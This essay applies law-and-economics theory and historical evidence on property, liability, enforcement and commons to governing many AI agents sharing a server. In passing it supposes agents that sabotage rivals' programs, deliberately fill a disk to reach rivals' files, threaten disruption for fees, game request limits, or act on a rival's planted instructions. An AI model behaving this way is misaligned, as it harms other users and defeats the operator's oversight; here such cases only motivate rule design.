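Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that harm of this kind runs in both directions, because restraining A to protect B harms A. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door, and silencing it would have meant more doctoring but fewer sweets. Total value is higher when the greater harm is avoided. A's job creates 80 and destroys 50, so running it yields a net gain of 30.

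If A and B can bargain for free, the job runs no matter which of them holds the right, though the right determines who ends up richer. Suppose A holds it. B would pay up to 50 to stop the job, but A would want at least 80, so they make no deal and A goes ahead. If B holds the right instead, A can offer 65 for permission, which leaves each of them 15 better off than if the job did not run.

The result changes if the two agents together have to spend 40 on reaching and enforcing a deal:

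| Who holds the right | Bargaining is free | Bargaining costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A may run the job | job runs, net gain 30 | job runs, net gain 30 |
| B may forbid the job | A buys permission, net gain 30 | no deal, net gain 0 |

A gains only 30 more from B's permission than B loses by giving it, so any bargaining cost above 30 prevents the deal. If the job were worth 50 and the damage were 80, the mistake would be to give the right to A. B would then have to pay A to stop, and a bargaining cost above 30 would let the harmful job run. A rule-maker who expects costly bargaining should therefore give the right to whichever side usually values it more. This requires some knowledge of the agents, which would be unnecessary if bargaining were free.

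Coase illustrated the argument with a cattle-raiser and a farmer on unfenced land, where a third steer would destroy crops worth 3 dollars. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping the steer costs 3 dollars in damages. If the cattle-raiser is not liable, the farmer will offer up to 3 dollars to have it removed, and keeping the steer means giving up that money. The third steer costs its owner 3 dollars in both cases, so the size of the herd is the same.

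The victim can sometimes avoid the harm at a lower cost than the agent that causes it. Suppose B could move its work to another machine at a cost of 10. The best result, worth 70, is for A to run the job and B to move. If A has the right, B will move to avoid the loss. If A has to compensate B for any loss, B has no reason to move unless A pays it to. If the two cannot bargain, B stays, A pays 50 in damages, and the agents are together 40 worse off than if B had moved. Coase makes the same point about a farmer who keeps planting a strip that the cattle will trample, because the cattle-raiser has to pay for the crop.

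The assumption of free bargaining has to include perfect knowledge, as Calabresi and Melamed (1972) point out in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. If B wrongly believes that A's job is worth 100, B may ask for 90 and get nothing, however quickly the two can exchange messages. This lack of knowledge is the obstacle behind the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Calabresi and Melamed add that willingness to pay depends on wealth, so different assignments of rights can lead to different uses even when bargaining costs nothing. An AI agent with a budget of 40 cannot buy a permission that costs 50, even for a job worth 80, unless it can borrow against the proceeds.

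Bargaining also gives agents a reason to make threats. Coase concedes that the cattle-raiser might enlarge the herd just to get a bigger payment for reducing it, but he regards this as a preliminary to the deal that doesn't change the final result. Such threats are more worrying on a server because a disruptive job, unlike extra cattle, may cost almost nothing to start, so an agent may be able to stop one for a fee and then start another. A right to cause harm is safer if its holder has to pay for the resources the harmful activity uses.

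Coase saw bargaining as one of several ways to deal with harm. A firm can buy up all the rights and replace bargains with orders, a government can regulate directly, and sometimes putting up with the harm costs least. Every option has costs, and Coase thought that only detailed study could show which option had the lowest costs in a given case.

Ng and colleagues describe a way to apply Coase's idea to many AI agents at once. The operator issues a fixed number of permits, each allowing one unit of harm, and the agents use or trade them. To tax harm, the operator would have to know what each unit costs the others, whereas trade in permits reveals a price. The operator still has to choose how many permits to issue. If it issues too many, permits are cheap and the agents do too much harm, which trading cannot correct unless the victims can buy up permits too.

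### Consent or compensation

Giving B the right to an undisturbed machine doesn't settle what happens if A wants to run its job anyway. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish two ways to protect such a right. Under a property rule, A needs B's consent and has to pay a price B accepts. Under a liability rule, A may run the job without B's consent but has to pay B a sum that an outside body sets.

A liability rule can let A run the job even when a bargaining cost of 40 would have prevented a deal. If an adjudicator sets damages at 50, A runs the job, pays B and keeps 30. If the job had been worth only 45, A would not have run it. The adjudicator needs to know what B loses, but not what the job is worth to A. If it puts the loss at 20, A will also run jobs worth 30 that cost B 50. If it puts the loss at 90, A will give up a job worth 80 unless B agrees to accept less. A property rule avoids these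 errors because B names its own price. The choice between the rules also depends on what the adjudicator costs to run and how often A and B would have agreed without one.

Consent is much harder to obtain when many owners each hold a veto. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of land divided among 1,000 owners, each of whom values a parcel at 8,000 dollars. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay an average of 100 dollars each to have a park there. The park is worth 10 million dollars to them and the land is worth 8 million to its owners, so everyone could gain from a sale. But each owner can hold out for a share of the 2 million dollar surplus, and if enough of them demand more than 10,000 dollars, the total exceeds what the town will pay. Residents are also tempted to claim that they don't care about the park, in the hope that others will pay for it. A government can avoid both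 problems by taking the land at a price it sets and taxing the residents.

AI agents would not necessarily do better than the landowners, even though they can exchange a thousand offers in the time a person needs to read one. Owners hold out because each can block the deal and hide what their parcel is worth, and faster negotiation changes neither. If a job would slightly slow 100 other agents, a rule that requires all of them to consent will probably block it, however valuable the job is.

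A property rule does better when few agents are involved and an outsider can't easily value the owner's loss. In the land example, an owner who asks for 12,000 dollars when the neighbours sold for 10,000 may be bluffing or may be attached to the place. The government pays the market price either way, knowing that this may be too little. A compute slot has a market price too, but an agent that loses its slot an hour before finishing a week-long calculation loses far more than that price. For private data or a password, an outside estimate may be useless.

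With accidents, by contrast, Calabresi and Melamed note that drivers cannot negotiate beforehand with everyone they might injure and buy the right to injure them. Similarly, an agent on a server often cannot tell in advance which other agents its job will slow down. A liability rule suits such cases as long as someone can measure the loss afterwards, and lost computing time is easier to measure than the harm from a bodily injury.

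The rules can also forbid a transfer, which Calabresi and Melamed call inalienability. One reason is that the transfer may harm third parties who are too numerous to bargain with, as when a landowner wants to sell to a polluter. Another is that the seller may be unfit to decide. The law will not enforce a contract that someone signed while drunk, and an agent whose input contains a rival's planted instructions seems to be in a comparable position. An operator could therefore let agents trade bandwidth freely but void any database transfer that the principal has not confirmed. The law already combines rules in this way for a house. A private buyer needs the owner's consent, the state can take the house for compensation, and a sale by an incompetent owner is void.

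### What outsiders need to know

Coase treats property as a list of separate permissions, such as the right to make noise or to let cattle graze, that courts can assign one by one. Smith (2017), in *The Economics of Property Law*, objects that this leaves out property's main function, which is to reduce the information people need. In principle, the law could define what each person may do to each other person with respect to each feature of each resource. For a server with 50 agents, 20 resources and 10 possible actions, that would take 245,000 entries (1,225 pairs of agents × 20 resources × 10 actions), many of which would depend on one another.

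Ownership replaces most of this list with a single duty to keep off other agents' things. An agent that finds a directory only needs to see that it belongs to someone else, and doesn't need to know who the owner is, what the files are for or what they are worth. Smith calls this information hiding, which is also the programmers' term for designing software modules so that the rest of the program can ignore their inner workings. The law uses a crude test to detect violations, such as whether someone crossed a boundary, and leaves the owner to manage everything inside.

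This argument is particularly relevant to heterogeneous agents. A rule such as "do not reduce the value of another agent's work" would require each agent to understand goals that may be very different from its own, and the agents in Anthropic's server experiment misread one another's goals from the start. An agent can obey a rule against writing to other agents' directories, and a program can enforce it, without understanding anything about those agents.

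The crude test of treating everyone who crosses a boundary as a trespasser stops working once several agents have legitimate access. Smith (2023), in *Entitlements to Things in a Complex World*, gives the example of land on which one person may pick berries and another may hunt small game. The owner has to distinguish good from bad behaviour among people who are allowed to be there. The same problem arises when three agents may edit one file. The operator can see that an agent changed a line but not whether the change was a repair or sabotage.

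Exclusion also does nothing about effects that cross a boundary when no one enters. A's job slows B down even though A never touches B's files. The law deals with such spillovers through rules about particular uses, which Smith calls governance. Nuisance law, for example, covers noise and smells between neighbours. Governance rules need much more information than exclusion, because someone has to compare the two uses. Smith advises keeping exclusion as the general rule and adding governance only where important effects cross the boundaries.

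Dividing resources into owned pieces also creates opportunities to exploit the boundaries between them. When everyone shares a pond but keeps the fish they catch, they catch too many. Agents with private budgets and a shared cache are similarly tempted to move as much as they can from the common side to the private side. Smith also warns against improving rights one at a time when they interact. For example, letting an agent use another's idle memory destroys part of the value of the owner's right if the owner relies on that spare capacity for sudden peaks. Boundaries work best where few effects cross them. Some work has no such boundary, as Anthropic's engineers found when every agent compiling the Linux kernel hit the same bug.

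### How strong a right should be

A rule-maker can grant rights that fall between full ownership and no right at all. The American regulator of radio spectrum has had to decide how strong a right its licences should give. A company that owns its frequencies outright has good reason to build expensive masts, but it is hard to dislodge when a better use for the frequencies appears. Dworczak and Muir (2024), in *A mechanism-design approach to property rights*, worked out which right is best when a rule-maker can choose from a very large class of rights.

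Their model has three parties. A designer sets the rights, a holder of those rights decides whether to invest in the resource, and an operator later decides on what terms to trade it. (Dworczak and Muir call the operator "the principal", a word that has another meaning in the study of AI agents.) The events take place in this order:

1. The designer gives the holder a menu of rights. Each right consists of a share *x* of the resource, between 0 and 1, and a payment *t* that the holder must make to claim it.
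2. The holder decides whether to pay a fixed cost to invest, which tends to raise the value of the resource to the holder.
3. The holder privately learns this value, and both sides learn what the operator would give up by leaving the resource with the holder.
4. The operator chooses the terms of trade that suit it best. It must leave the holder at least as well off as the holder's best option on the menu would.

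The last step creates what economists call a hold-up problem. Suppose an agent rents a machine that is worth 40 to it, and could raise that value to 60 by spending 10 to tune its software for the machine. If the operator can guess the new value when it resets the rent next month, it will ask for nearly 60, and the agent will have spent 10 for nothing. An agent that foresees this will not tune its software, and the increase of 20 in value is lost.

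A right to renew at a price of 45 solves the problem. An agent that tunes its software ends up with 60 − 45 − 10 = 5, and an agent that doesn't tune gains nothing from the right. Full ownership would also make tuning worthwhile. But an owner that pays nothing to stay would keep the machine even if it turned out to be worth only 20 to it, unless the operator bought it back, and the operator doesn't know what price would be enough. An agent that had to pay 45 to stay would leave in that case without being bought out.

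Dworczak and Muir prove that some optimal menu contains at most two rights, whatever the designer and the operator want. One is an option to own, a right to the whole resource at a price fixed in advance. This option amounts to full ownership if the price is zero and to no right at all if the price is very high. A second right is needed only if investing is costly enough. If the designer can observe the investment, the second right is a cash payment for making it. Otherwise it is a partial right, such as half of a machine's capacity or an even chance of keeping all of it.

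Dworczak and Muir's proof works backwards from the operator's decision. It shows that the operator can determine which holders the guaranteed minimum will matter for before knowing how high that minimum is. The operator's best terms therefore change in proportion to the rights on the menu, which makes the designer's choice a linear problem. If there is no need to encourage investment, this problem has a solution with a single cut-off, where holders who value the resource above the price claim it and the rest do not. Requiring that investment be worthwhile adds one constraint, which can add at most one more step to the menu.

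The theorem describes the form of the best right, but not its price. To set the price, the designer has to know how the holder's value is distributed with and without the investment, and what the operator wants. This is the kind of knowledge that a second-price auction makes unnecessary. The model also has only one holder, so it doesn't determine which agent should receive the right, and it assumes that the rights cannot vary with later events even if everyone can observe them. (Dworczak and Muir extend their methods to rights that do vary.)

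If the operator and the designer both want only to maximise total value, and the investment affects only the holder's private value, the best policy is to give the holder no right. The operator then has no reason to extract the gains from the investment. These rights therefore protect the holder against an operator with its own interests, such as a cloud company that sells to the agents on its machines. For that case, Dworczak and Muir's result is a good reason to prefer a lease with a guaranteed renewal price to outright ownership or a rental that the company can reprice at will.

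### Rules, standards and how often they apply

When agents disagree about what their rights cover, they need an adjudicator, who can apply either precise rules or general standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. A rule is usually more expensive to create, because someone has to work out its content in advance. But a standard is more expensive to use, because each agent has to predict what it means and the adjudicator has to decide what it requires in each case.

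The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule that sets a precise limit on bandwidth costs 1,000 to write and 1 to apply in each case, while a standard such as "no unreasonable use of bandwidth" costs 100 to write and 10 to apply. The standard is cheaper below 100 cases and the rule is cheaper above that. AI agents make so many decisions that questions about bandwidth will pass such a threshold quickly. A dispute over who owns a program that two agents wrote together may come up only once, in a form nobody foresaw, so a detailed rule for it would be a waste.

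A language model can apply a standard to a set of facts for much less than a human judge would charge. That weakens the case for rules over standards, but Kaplow's comparison also includes the costs to those who have to obey. People are more likely to act as the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires. An agent can immediately check its request count against a fixed limit. But to predict whether an adjudicator will find its use "unreasonable", it has to guess how another model will interpret the word, and agents built on different models may guess differently.

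Standards also bring back the problem of exaggeration, because whether a use is reasonable depends on how badly the agent needs it. Under a flat limit of 10 requests a minute, an agent gains nothing by claiming an urgent deadline.

Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and detailed law. The fault rules are often criticised for, treating different cases alike, is a fault of simple rules. A limit could vary with the hour, the type of job and the load on the machine, and still be fixed in advance. Software agents can follow a table with a thousand entries more easily than people can, so their rules can be far more detailed than ordinary traffic law, though someone still has to work out the correct entries.

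### When a penalty deters

Fixing the content of the law doesn't make agents obey it. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analysed enforcement as an economic choice. A government decides how much to spend on police and courts, which affects the chance of catching and convicting an offender, and how large the punishment should be and what form it should take. Someone who weighs costs against benefits will refrain from an offence only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. For a court that depends on complaints, this condition is

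chance of a report × chance of proof × penalty > gain.

Suppose an agent gains 20 by stopping a rival's program. If the rival reports this half the time, and the adjudicator can identify the culprit in 40% of reported cases, the agent faces a 20% chance of a penalty. The penalty must exceed 100 to deter the agent. If better records let the adjudicator identify the culprit in 90% of reported cases, the necessary penalty falls to about 44. Higher penalties and better records are therefore substitutes, although better records also protect the innocent.

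Mistaken penalties weaken deterrence, because an agent that may be punished for an offence it did not commit gains less by behaving well. Suppose the adjudicator wrongly penalises an honest agent 5% of the time. Committing the offence then raises the chance of a penalty by only 15 percentage points, from 5% to 20%, so the penalty has to exceed 133 to deter it. If the adjudicator punished honest agents as often as guilty ones, no penalty would deter anyone. Larger penalties also make errors more harmful. At a penalty of 134, an honest agent expects to lose about 6.7 to mistakes, and would do better to leave if it earns less than that from the server. Rivals can file false reports, so an operator that makes complaints easier to file also has to make them harder to fake.

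A penalty should exceed the gain only for acts that should never happen. A's job was worth 80 and harmed B by only 50, so deterring it would waste 30. In such cases the expected payment should equal the harm. If an offender pays in only one case out of five, damages of 50 mean an expected payment of 10, and A would run jobs that do far more harm than good. Damages of 250 raise the expected payment to 50, so A would still run the job worth 80 but not one worth 40. This is close to Becker's view of criminal law, which the Encyclopedia of Law and Economics describes as treating crime as an external effect and making offenders compensate for it. Since enforcement also costs money, the level of crime that minimises society's total loss is, in Becker's analysis, usually above zero.

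The condition is reliable only if its assumption about the agent is correct. Two agents facing the same penalty may differ in what they gain, how likely they think detection is and how much the penalty matters to them. An operator that knows none of this can set the penalty to deter the agent with the largest plausible gain, but it will then penalize the others too heavily when it makes a mistake. A language-model agent may also not weigh expected penalties, which is why researchers have begun to measure how such agents respond to sanctions.

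### Offenders with nothing to lose

In the example without judicial error, the penalty had to exceed 100. If the offending agent has a budget of 60 and the court can take nothing else, the largest possible penalty is 60, and the agent will commit the offence. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Lawyers call people judgment-proof when they cannot pay what a court awards against them.

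The problem affects careless agents as well as malicious ones. Suppose an agent's job has a one in ten chance of corrupting a neighbour's data, which would cost the neighbour 500. A backup that costs 20 would prevent the loss. The expected harm is 50, so the agent should make the backup. But an agent that can lose at most 60 has an expected liability of only 6, so it will skip the backup. Raising the damages from 500 to 5,000 would make no difference, because the agent could not pay either sum. It would make the backup only if it stood to lose more than 200.

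An operator can require each agent to leave a deposit of more than 200 before it starts. This works for careless agents, but it also excludes honest agents with small budgets, as a fee for each bidder's name does in an auction. Compulsory insurance costs honest agents less because many agents share the risk. However, the insurer has to find out which agents are careful and charge them less, or the agents will have little reason to make backups. Alternatively, the operator can make the principal liable, which helps if the principal has assets and the operator can reliably identify it. Identification matters because a principal that wants to avoid paying for its risks has a reason to take them through an agent with an almost empty account.

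Where none of these is possible, damages cannot work, and the operator has to rely on prevention. For example, it could withhold write access to the neighbour's data, or refuse to run the job until the backup exists. A mixed population will probably need deterrence for agents that have something to lose and tighter technical limits for the rest.

### Cases that no rule covers

So far, the adjudicator has only had to establish what happened and apply the law. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the observation that contracts almost never cover everything. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People cannot foresee every event, and writing rules for all the events they can foresee would cost too much. A court may also be unable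 to verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later or want a judge with better information to fill it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for largely the same reasons that contracts are. In their example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because human contracts also have implied terms. The worker knows that breaking the vase could lead to a claim for damages, a lost job or a bad reputation, and can work out what a court or the neighbours would think of it. Both sides can therefore sign a short contract without much fear of what it omits.

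The robot in this example is simpler than today's language-model agents, which have learned from human text that people object to broken vases. But an agent can know common norms without knowing which one applies. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's variations on the example, the boxes might contain equipment that trauma patients need urgently, so that nobody cares about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to those same patients. They conclude that nobody can build a community's norms into a system once and for all, and conjecture that any robust solution will need sources of norms outside the system's own objective. Courts and informal sanctions are two such sources, and trading communities have combined them, as in medieval merchant courts.

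An example shows how far a fixed rule could replace such an outside body. Suppose only the owner of a directory may change the files in it. A faulty program belonging to agent B fills the shared disk with temporary files, and every job on the server will fail within ten minutes. Agent A could delete the files, but the rule forbids it. The operator might add an exception for emergencies, but then someone has to decide what counts as an emergency. A precise exception, such as "when the disk is 99% full", removes this discretion but lets an agent get access to its rivals' files by deliberately filling the disk. The operator can forbid that too, but will then need to define what counts as deliberate.

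Enforcing only what a program can measure may make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about agents with several tasks. Paying teachers for their pupils' test scores makes them teach to the test and neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, a strict limit on the number of requests may lead agents to send fewer but much larger ones. If an operator cannot measure the harm done by large requests, a looser limit may work better.

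A fixed rule can name who decides when no other rule covers a case. In the economic theory that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on, this is the purpose of ownership. A contract cannot specify every use of a machine, so the owner decides on the uses it leaves open. Ownership should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the total value. This rule settles who decides in every case, even unforeseen ones, but the result can be bad when the owner's decision harms others. In the case of the full disk, the rule leaves the decision to B, whose program caused the problem.

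A better fixed rule for that case would let the operator pause any program that threatens the shared disk, keep its files intact and refer the dispute to an adjudicator within an hour. The rule leaves open who is in the right and needs no definition of an emergency beyond the operator's judgment. It works because pausing a program is easier to reverse than deleting files. The operator might abuse this power, so the adjudicator should be independent and able to order compensation.

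The adjudicator has to be a person or an AI system that can judge a new case on its facts, because another fixed program would have the same gaps as the rules it applies. Judgment makes errors more likely, and errors weaken deterrence. It also helps agents before they act only if they can predict it. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account, the human worker avoids the vase because both sides know how outsiders would fill the gap and expect those outsiders to be neutral. Agents built by strangers start without this shared knowledge. An adjudicator can supply some of it by publishing its decisions with reasons, so that an agent that finds a full disk can look up how an earlier case was decided.

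## Evidence from human markets and courts

An adjudicator that publishes its decisions can influence even agents it has no power to punish, because others can read the decisions and refuse to deal with anyone who ignores them. Medieval long-distance trade is the usual example. A merchant who sold bad cloth and left town was beyond the local court's reach, and the buyer might never meet him again. Economists have used this trade to argue that strangers can rely on one another's promises without a state, but historians have disputed much of the argument.

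### A court without police

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Milgrom, North and Weingast modelled a judge who keeps records but cannot force anyone to pay. Two merchants meet, trade once and never meet again. Each earns 1 if both are honest. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, which amounts to not trading, neither earns anything.

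If all merchants knew how the others had behaved, they would not need a judge. A cheat would meet the same treatment from the next partner, and merchants who traded often enough would stay honest to avoid it. Without that knowledge, cheating has no later cost and everybody cheats. The judge supplies the missing information as follows:

1. Before trading, each merchant can pay the judge a fee to ask whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
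2. The two merchants trade, and each decides whether to be honest.
3. A merchant who paid for a query in step 1 can appeal to the judge, which also costs something.
4. If the merchant was honest and the partner cheated, the judge awards damages. The model assumes that the judge always finds out the truth.
5. The cheat pays the damages or refuses.
6. The judge puts anyone who refuses on a permanent list of defaulters.

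In Milgrom and colleagues' most demanding example, cheating earns a merchant 7, a query costs one third and an appeal costs 3. Any payment of damages loses half its value, as it might if a merchant had to sell land to raise the money. Merchants value each trade at 0.9 of the one before it.

The other decisions depend on the last one, whether to pay damages. An honest merchant keeps two thirds of the profit from each trade, so all future trades are worth 6 (two thirds times 9). A cheat will therefore pay to stay off the list as long as paying costs no more than 6. At that cost the victim receives 3, which just covers the appeal. Cheating earns 6 more than honesty, and the damages cancel this gain. Merchants have a reason to pay for a query because without one they cannot appeal, so a partner can cheat them without penalty. They also have a reason to avoid anyone on the list, since a defaulter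 has no future trade to protect.

In general, the system works if

(1 − *Q*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ the larger of *α* − 1 and *f*(*C*).

Here *Q* is the price of a query, *C* the cost of an appeal, *J* the damages, *f*(*J*) the cost of paying them, *α* the earnings from cheating, and *δ* the value of the next trade relative to the current one. The left side, the value of all future trade, must be at least the cost of paying damages, which must be high enough to deter cheating and make an appeal worthwhile.

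The example only just meets this condition. If merchants valued the next trade at 0.8 of the current one, their future trade would be worth about 2.7, and a cheat would leave rather than give up 6. The value of future trade therefore limits how large penalties can be. If the judge could establish the truth in only half the cases, Becker's condition for deterrence would require a penalty of 12, which nobody would pay.

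The court is cheap to run when it works, because nobody cheats. Merchants pay only for queries, and nobody has to appeal or pay damages. The judge needs to record only unpaid judgments, not each merchant's full history.

Milgrom and colleagues also consider a judge who threatens to list honest merchants unless they pay a bribe. Merchants can resist if they expect that anyone who pays once will have to pay every time. They then refuse the bribe and forgo the trade, so the judge loses a fee. But this defence requires future trade to be worth more than the basic system requires, and it fails in the example above. A merchant could pay a small bribe, cheat for 7 and leave for good, which is better than future trade worth 6. Milgrom and colleagues suspect that bribes to hide a real default are even harder to prevent.

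### Who ran the courts at the Champagne fairs

The model draws partly on the Champagne fairs, where merchants from Flanders, Italy and elsewhere traded in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. According to Milgrom and colleagues, merchants there did not have to consult a judge before each contract because the fairs kept out anyone who had not paid what the courts had ordered.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, re-examined the evidence and found no private judges. The counts who ruled Champagne ran four levels of courts, and foreign merchants could bring cases at most of them. From the 1170s the counts also appointed fair-wardens, whom Milgrom and colleagues had taken for private judges. By the 1260s these wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail people. Merchants could also use town courts and church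 courts. At the autumn fair in Provins, one priory held court for seven days, charged modest fees and usually sat until midnight on the last day to get through its cases. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that competition among the courts gave them a reason to judge impartially.

The wardens had less power over debtors who had gone home. After 1260 they could write to the authorities where the debtor was staying, and after at least three letters they could threaten to ban that place's merchants from the fairs. London's authorities delayed for seven years, and Florence's once replied that they were too busy. Merchants from Cahors attended in 1264 despite a ban. Bans cannot explain the fairs' success, because Edwards and Ogilvie found no evidence that anyone used bans to enforce merchants' contracts between 1180 and 1260, when the fairs were already Europe's leading market.

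The economic historian Avner Greif argued that the fairs relied on collective reprisals, in which a community of merchants was liable for each member's debts. Edwards and Ogilvie object that the count's officials imposed the bans, and that the bans targeted the legal system that had failed to collect the debt. When the mayor of London declined to arrest a Florentine debtor in 1299, the wardens threatened London's merchants rather than Florence's.

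Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that debtors paid before 1260 because the courts could force them to while they were in Champagne, and because a debtor who stayed away for good lost access to the best market in Europe. Their critique is convincing about who ran the courts, and it makes the fairs a poor example of order without a public authority. But the second reason is the same as in Milgrom and colleagues' model, so future trade remains part of the explanation.

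The counts of Champagne were much like the operator of a trading platform. The fairs brought them large revenues, so they had a reason to protect all merchants, and they granted local traders no privileges over foreign ones. The French crown, which took over Champagne in 1285, had other priorities. In January 1297 royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and sold their goods. The crown repeatedly extracted large payments from Italian merchants. Tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298 and 1,760 by about 1310. Edwards and Ogilvie make a good case that the crown's policies started this decline. Merchants had no court that could hold the crown to the old rules, and users of a platform have the same problem if its operator is also its highest judge.

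### The Maghribi traders

A similar dispute concerns the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean who sold their goods through agents overseas. Many of their letters survived in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue's store of old documents. Greif argued from these letters that the traders formed a coalition whose members refused to hire any agent who had cheated one of them. In *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?*, Klein (2008) summarises Greif's argument that close social ties, repeated dealings and careful record-keeping took the place of state enforcement.

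Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, dispute this reading, arguing that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed and that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce agreements with their agents. They accept that some traders had a web of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that many of the legal actions Edwards and Ogilvie cite had nothing to do with trade. A later version of the reply uses quantitative analyses of all available primary sources to reject the claim that relations between merchants and agents were based on law.

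The letters may never settle the question, because an effective threat of boycott would deter most cheating and leave few boycotts in the documents, just as nobody ever appeals in Milgrom and colleagues' model. An effective court would likewise leave few lawsuits. Both sides accept that reputation mattered to some extent, but they disagree about how much the law added. Even on Greif's account, the Maghribis were a closed group with a common origin and religion, so their example provides little evidence about AI agents whose builders have never met.

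### Commons that their users govern

Merchants trade goods that already have owners, but a pasture or a fishery often has many users and no single owner, like the shared bandwidth of a server. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that, contrary to a common view, private property and state control are not the only ways to keep users from ruining such a resource.

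Ostrom's long-lived cases were mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest had lasted more than a century. She compared them with fragile or failed arrangements, including fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka and groundwater basins in California, and derived eight design principles from the comparison:

1. The resource and the group of people who may use it have clear boundaries.
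2. The rules fit local conditions, and what users take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most of the people who have to follow the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness and number of offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
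8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with its own rules.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, families owned their fields privately but shared the alpine meadows. Under a rule from 1517, nobody could send more cows to the meadows than they could feed over the winter. An official enforced this limit and kept half the fines. The rule also resists false names, because a family does not get more hay by dividing it among three names. An operator could copy this feature by giving each agent bandwidth in proportion to its deposit, although that would favour rich principals.

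Fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, used to fight over the best spots. They eventually agreed to draw lots for starting places each September and move one place each day. The fisher whose turn it was would confront anyone who stayed too long at a good spot, so the group needed little other monitoring. A rota for compute slots would also need little monitoring, as long as the next agent in line could report an overstay and get the slot.

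Small first penalties could work in Ostrom's cases because neighbours saw most offences, and because an offender who continued faced larger penalties and eventually exclusion. A light fine also does less harm when the offence was a mistake. On their own, though, small penalties seem to conflict with Becker's condition, since a small fine is unlikely to exceed the gain from a serious offence. An agent that commits one very profitable offence and then disappears never faces the larger penalties.

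The third principle limits how fixed the rules should be. The Törbel and Alanya rules were simple enough for a program to enforce, but the people who lived under them could change them when conditions changed. An operator can fix the amendment procedure but let the rules themselves change. The operator must then decide who votes, which is difficult when one principal can run a thousand agents.

Ostrom based her principles on a small number of case studies, mostly from other researchers' fieldwork, which she chose because they would be informative rather than at random. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) later reviewed 91 studies and found the principles well supported overall. This is good evidence that successful commons tend to follow the principles, but weaker evidence that adopting them would rescue a failing one. The successful commons may have lasted partly because they had stable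 populations who depended on the resource for their living and expected their children to depend on it too.

### Property among strangers in the laboratory

An experimenter can start several groups under the same conditions and without any rule of property, which no historian or field researcher can do. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson ran such an experiment in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (2010), and *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property* (Wilson, 2015) describes the design. Eight students each control a field and a house on a screen. The field produces red and blue items, and the house turns items into money at the end of each period. Half the students gain from specialising in red, and the other half from specialising in blue. Students who work alone can earn 30 or 26 cents, depending on their type, while two students of different types who specialise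 and trade can earn 90 and 80 cents.

The instructions don't mention that participants can move items to other people's houses or take items from them. Participants have to discover both, and can discuss them in a chat room. A session lasts 67 minutes. Participants start in separate pairs, which the software later joins into groups of four and then one group of eight.

Kimbrough and colleagues found that the groups that established property organised themselves, understood the gains from trade, convinced their members that everyone would be better off without theft, and showed by their actions that they meant it. In further versions, participants could also protect their items privately, but this tended to make outcomes worse. In an interview on the podcast Free Thoughts, Wilson loosely estimated that one session in six, or one and a half in twelve, had settled on rules of property. He added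 that tools for shunning thieves could backfire, because people closed themselves off and stopped trading too.

A follow-up, Kimbrough's *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (2010), had a much higher success rate. It put all eight participants together from the beginning, and in five of six sessions they invented a convention of "mutual taking". According to Wilson, houses were off limits but anyone could take items from a field, so people left in their fields whatever they wanted to trade. Kimbrough had also tried to predict the results with simple software agents tuned to match human behaviour under protected property. The prediction failed because the agents could not invent the convention. When Kimbrough made it available to them, they adopted it and again behaved like the human participants. Six sessions are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but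 the failed prediction shows a risk in testing rules only on agents that behave in familiar ways.

In another experiment that Wilson describes, six people caught moving circles worth 60 or 100 cents in a virtual sea. If two people caught the same circle, it lost half its value. The design imitated two customs of American whalers. Under the first, a whale belonged to a ship only while the harpoon line held it fast. Under the second, which whalers used for faster and more dangerous whales, it belonged to the first ship whose marked harpoon was in it, even if the line had come loose. Cooperative groups readily adopted the first rule for slow circles but did not reliably adopt the second for fast ones, although they could buy coloured lines that marked a circle as theirs. Wilson suggests that people sympathise more readily with someone who loses a thing in hand than with someone who loses only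 the prospect of it. A rule that people find hard to develop themselves may still be useful, so this result is a reason for an operator to write such rules in advance.

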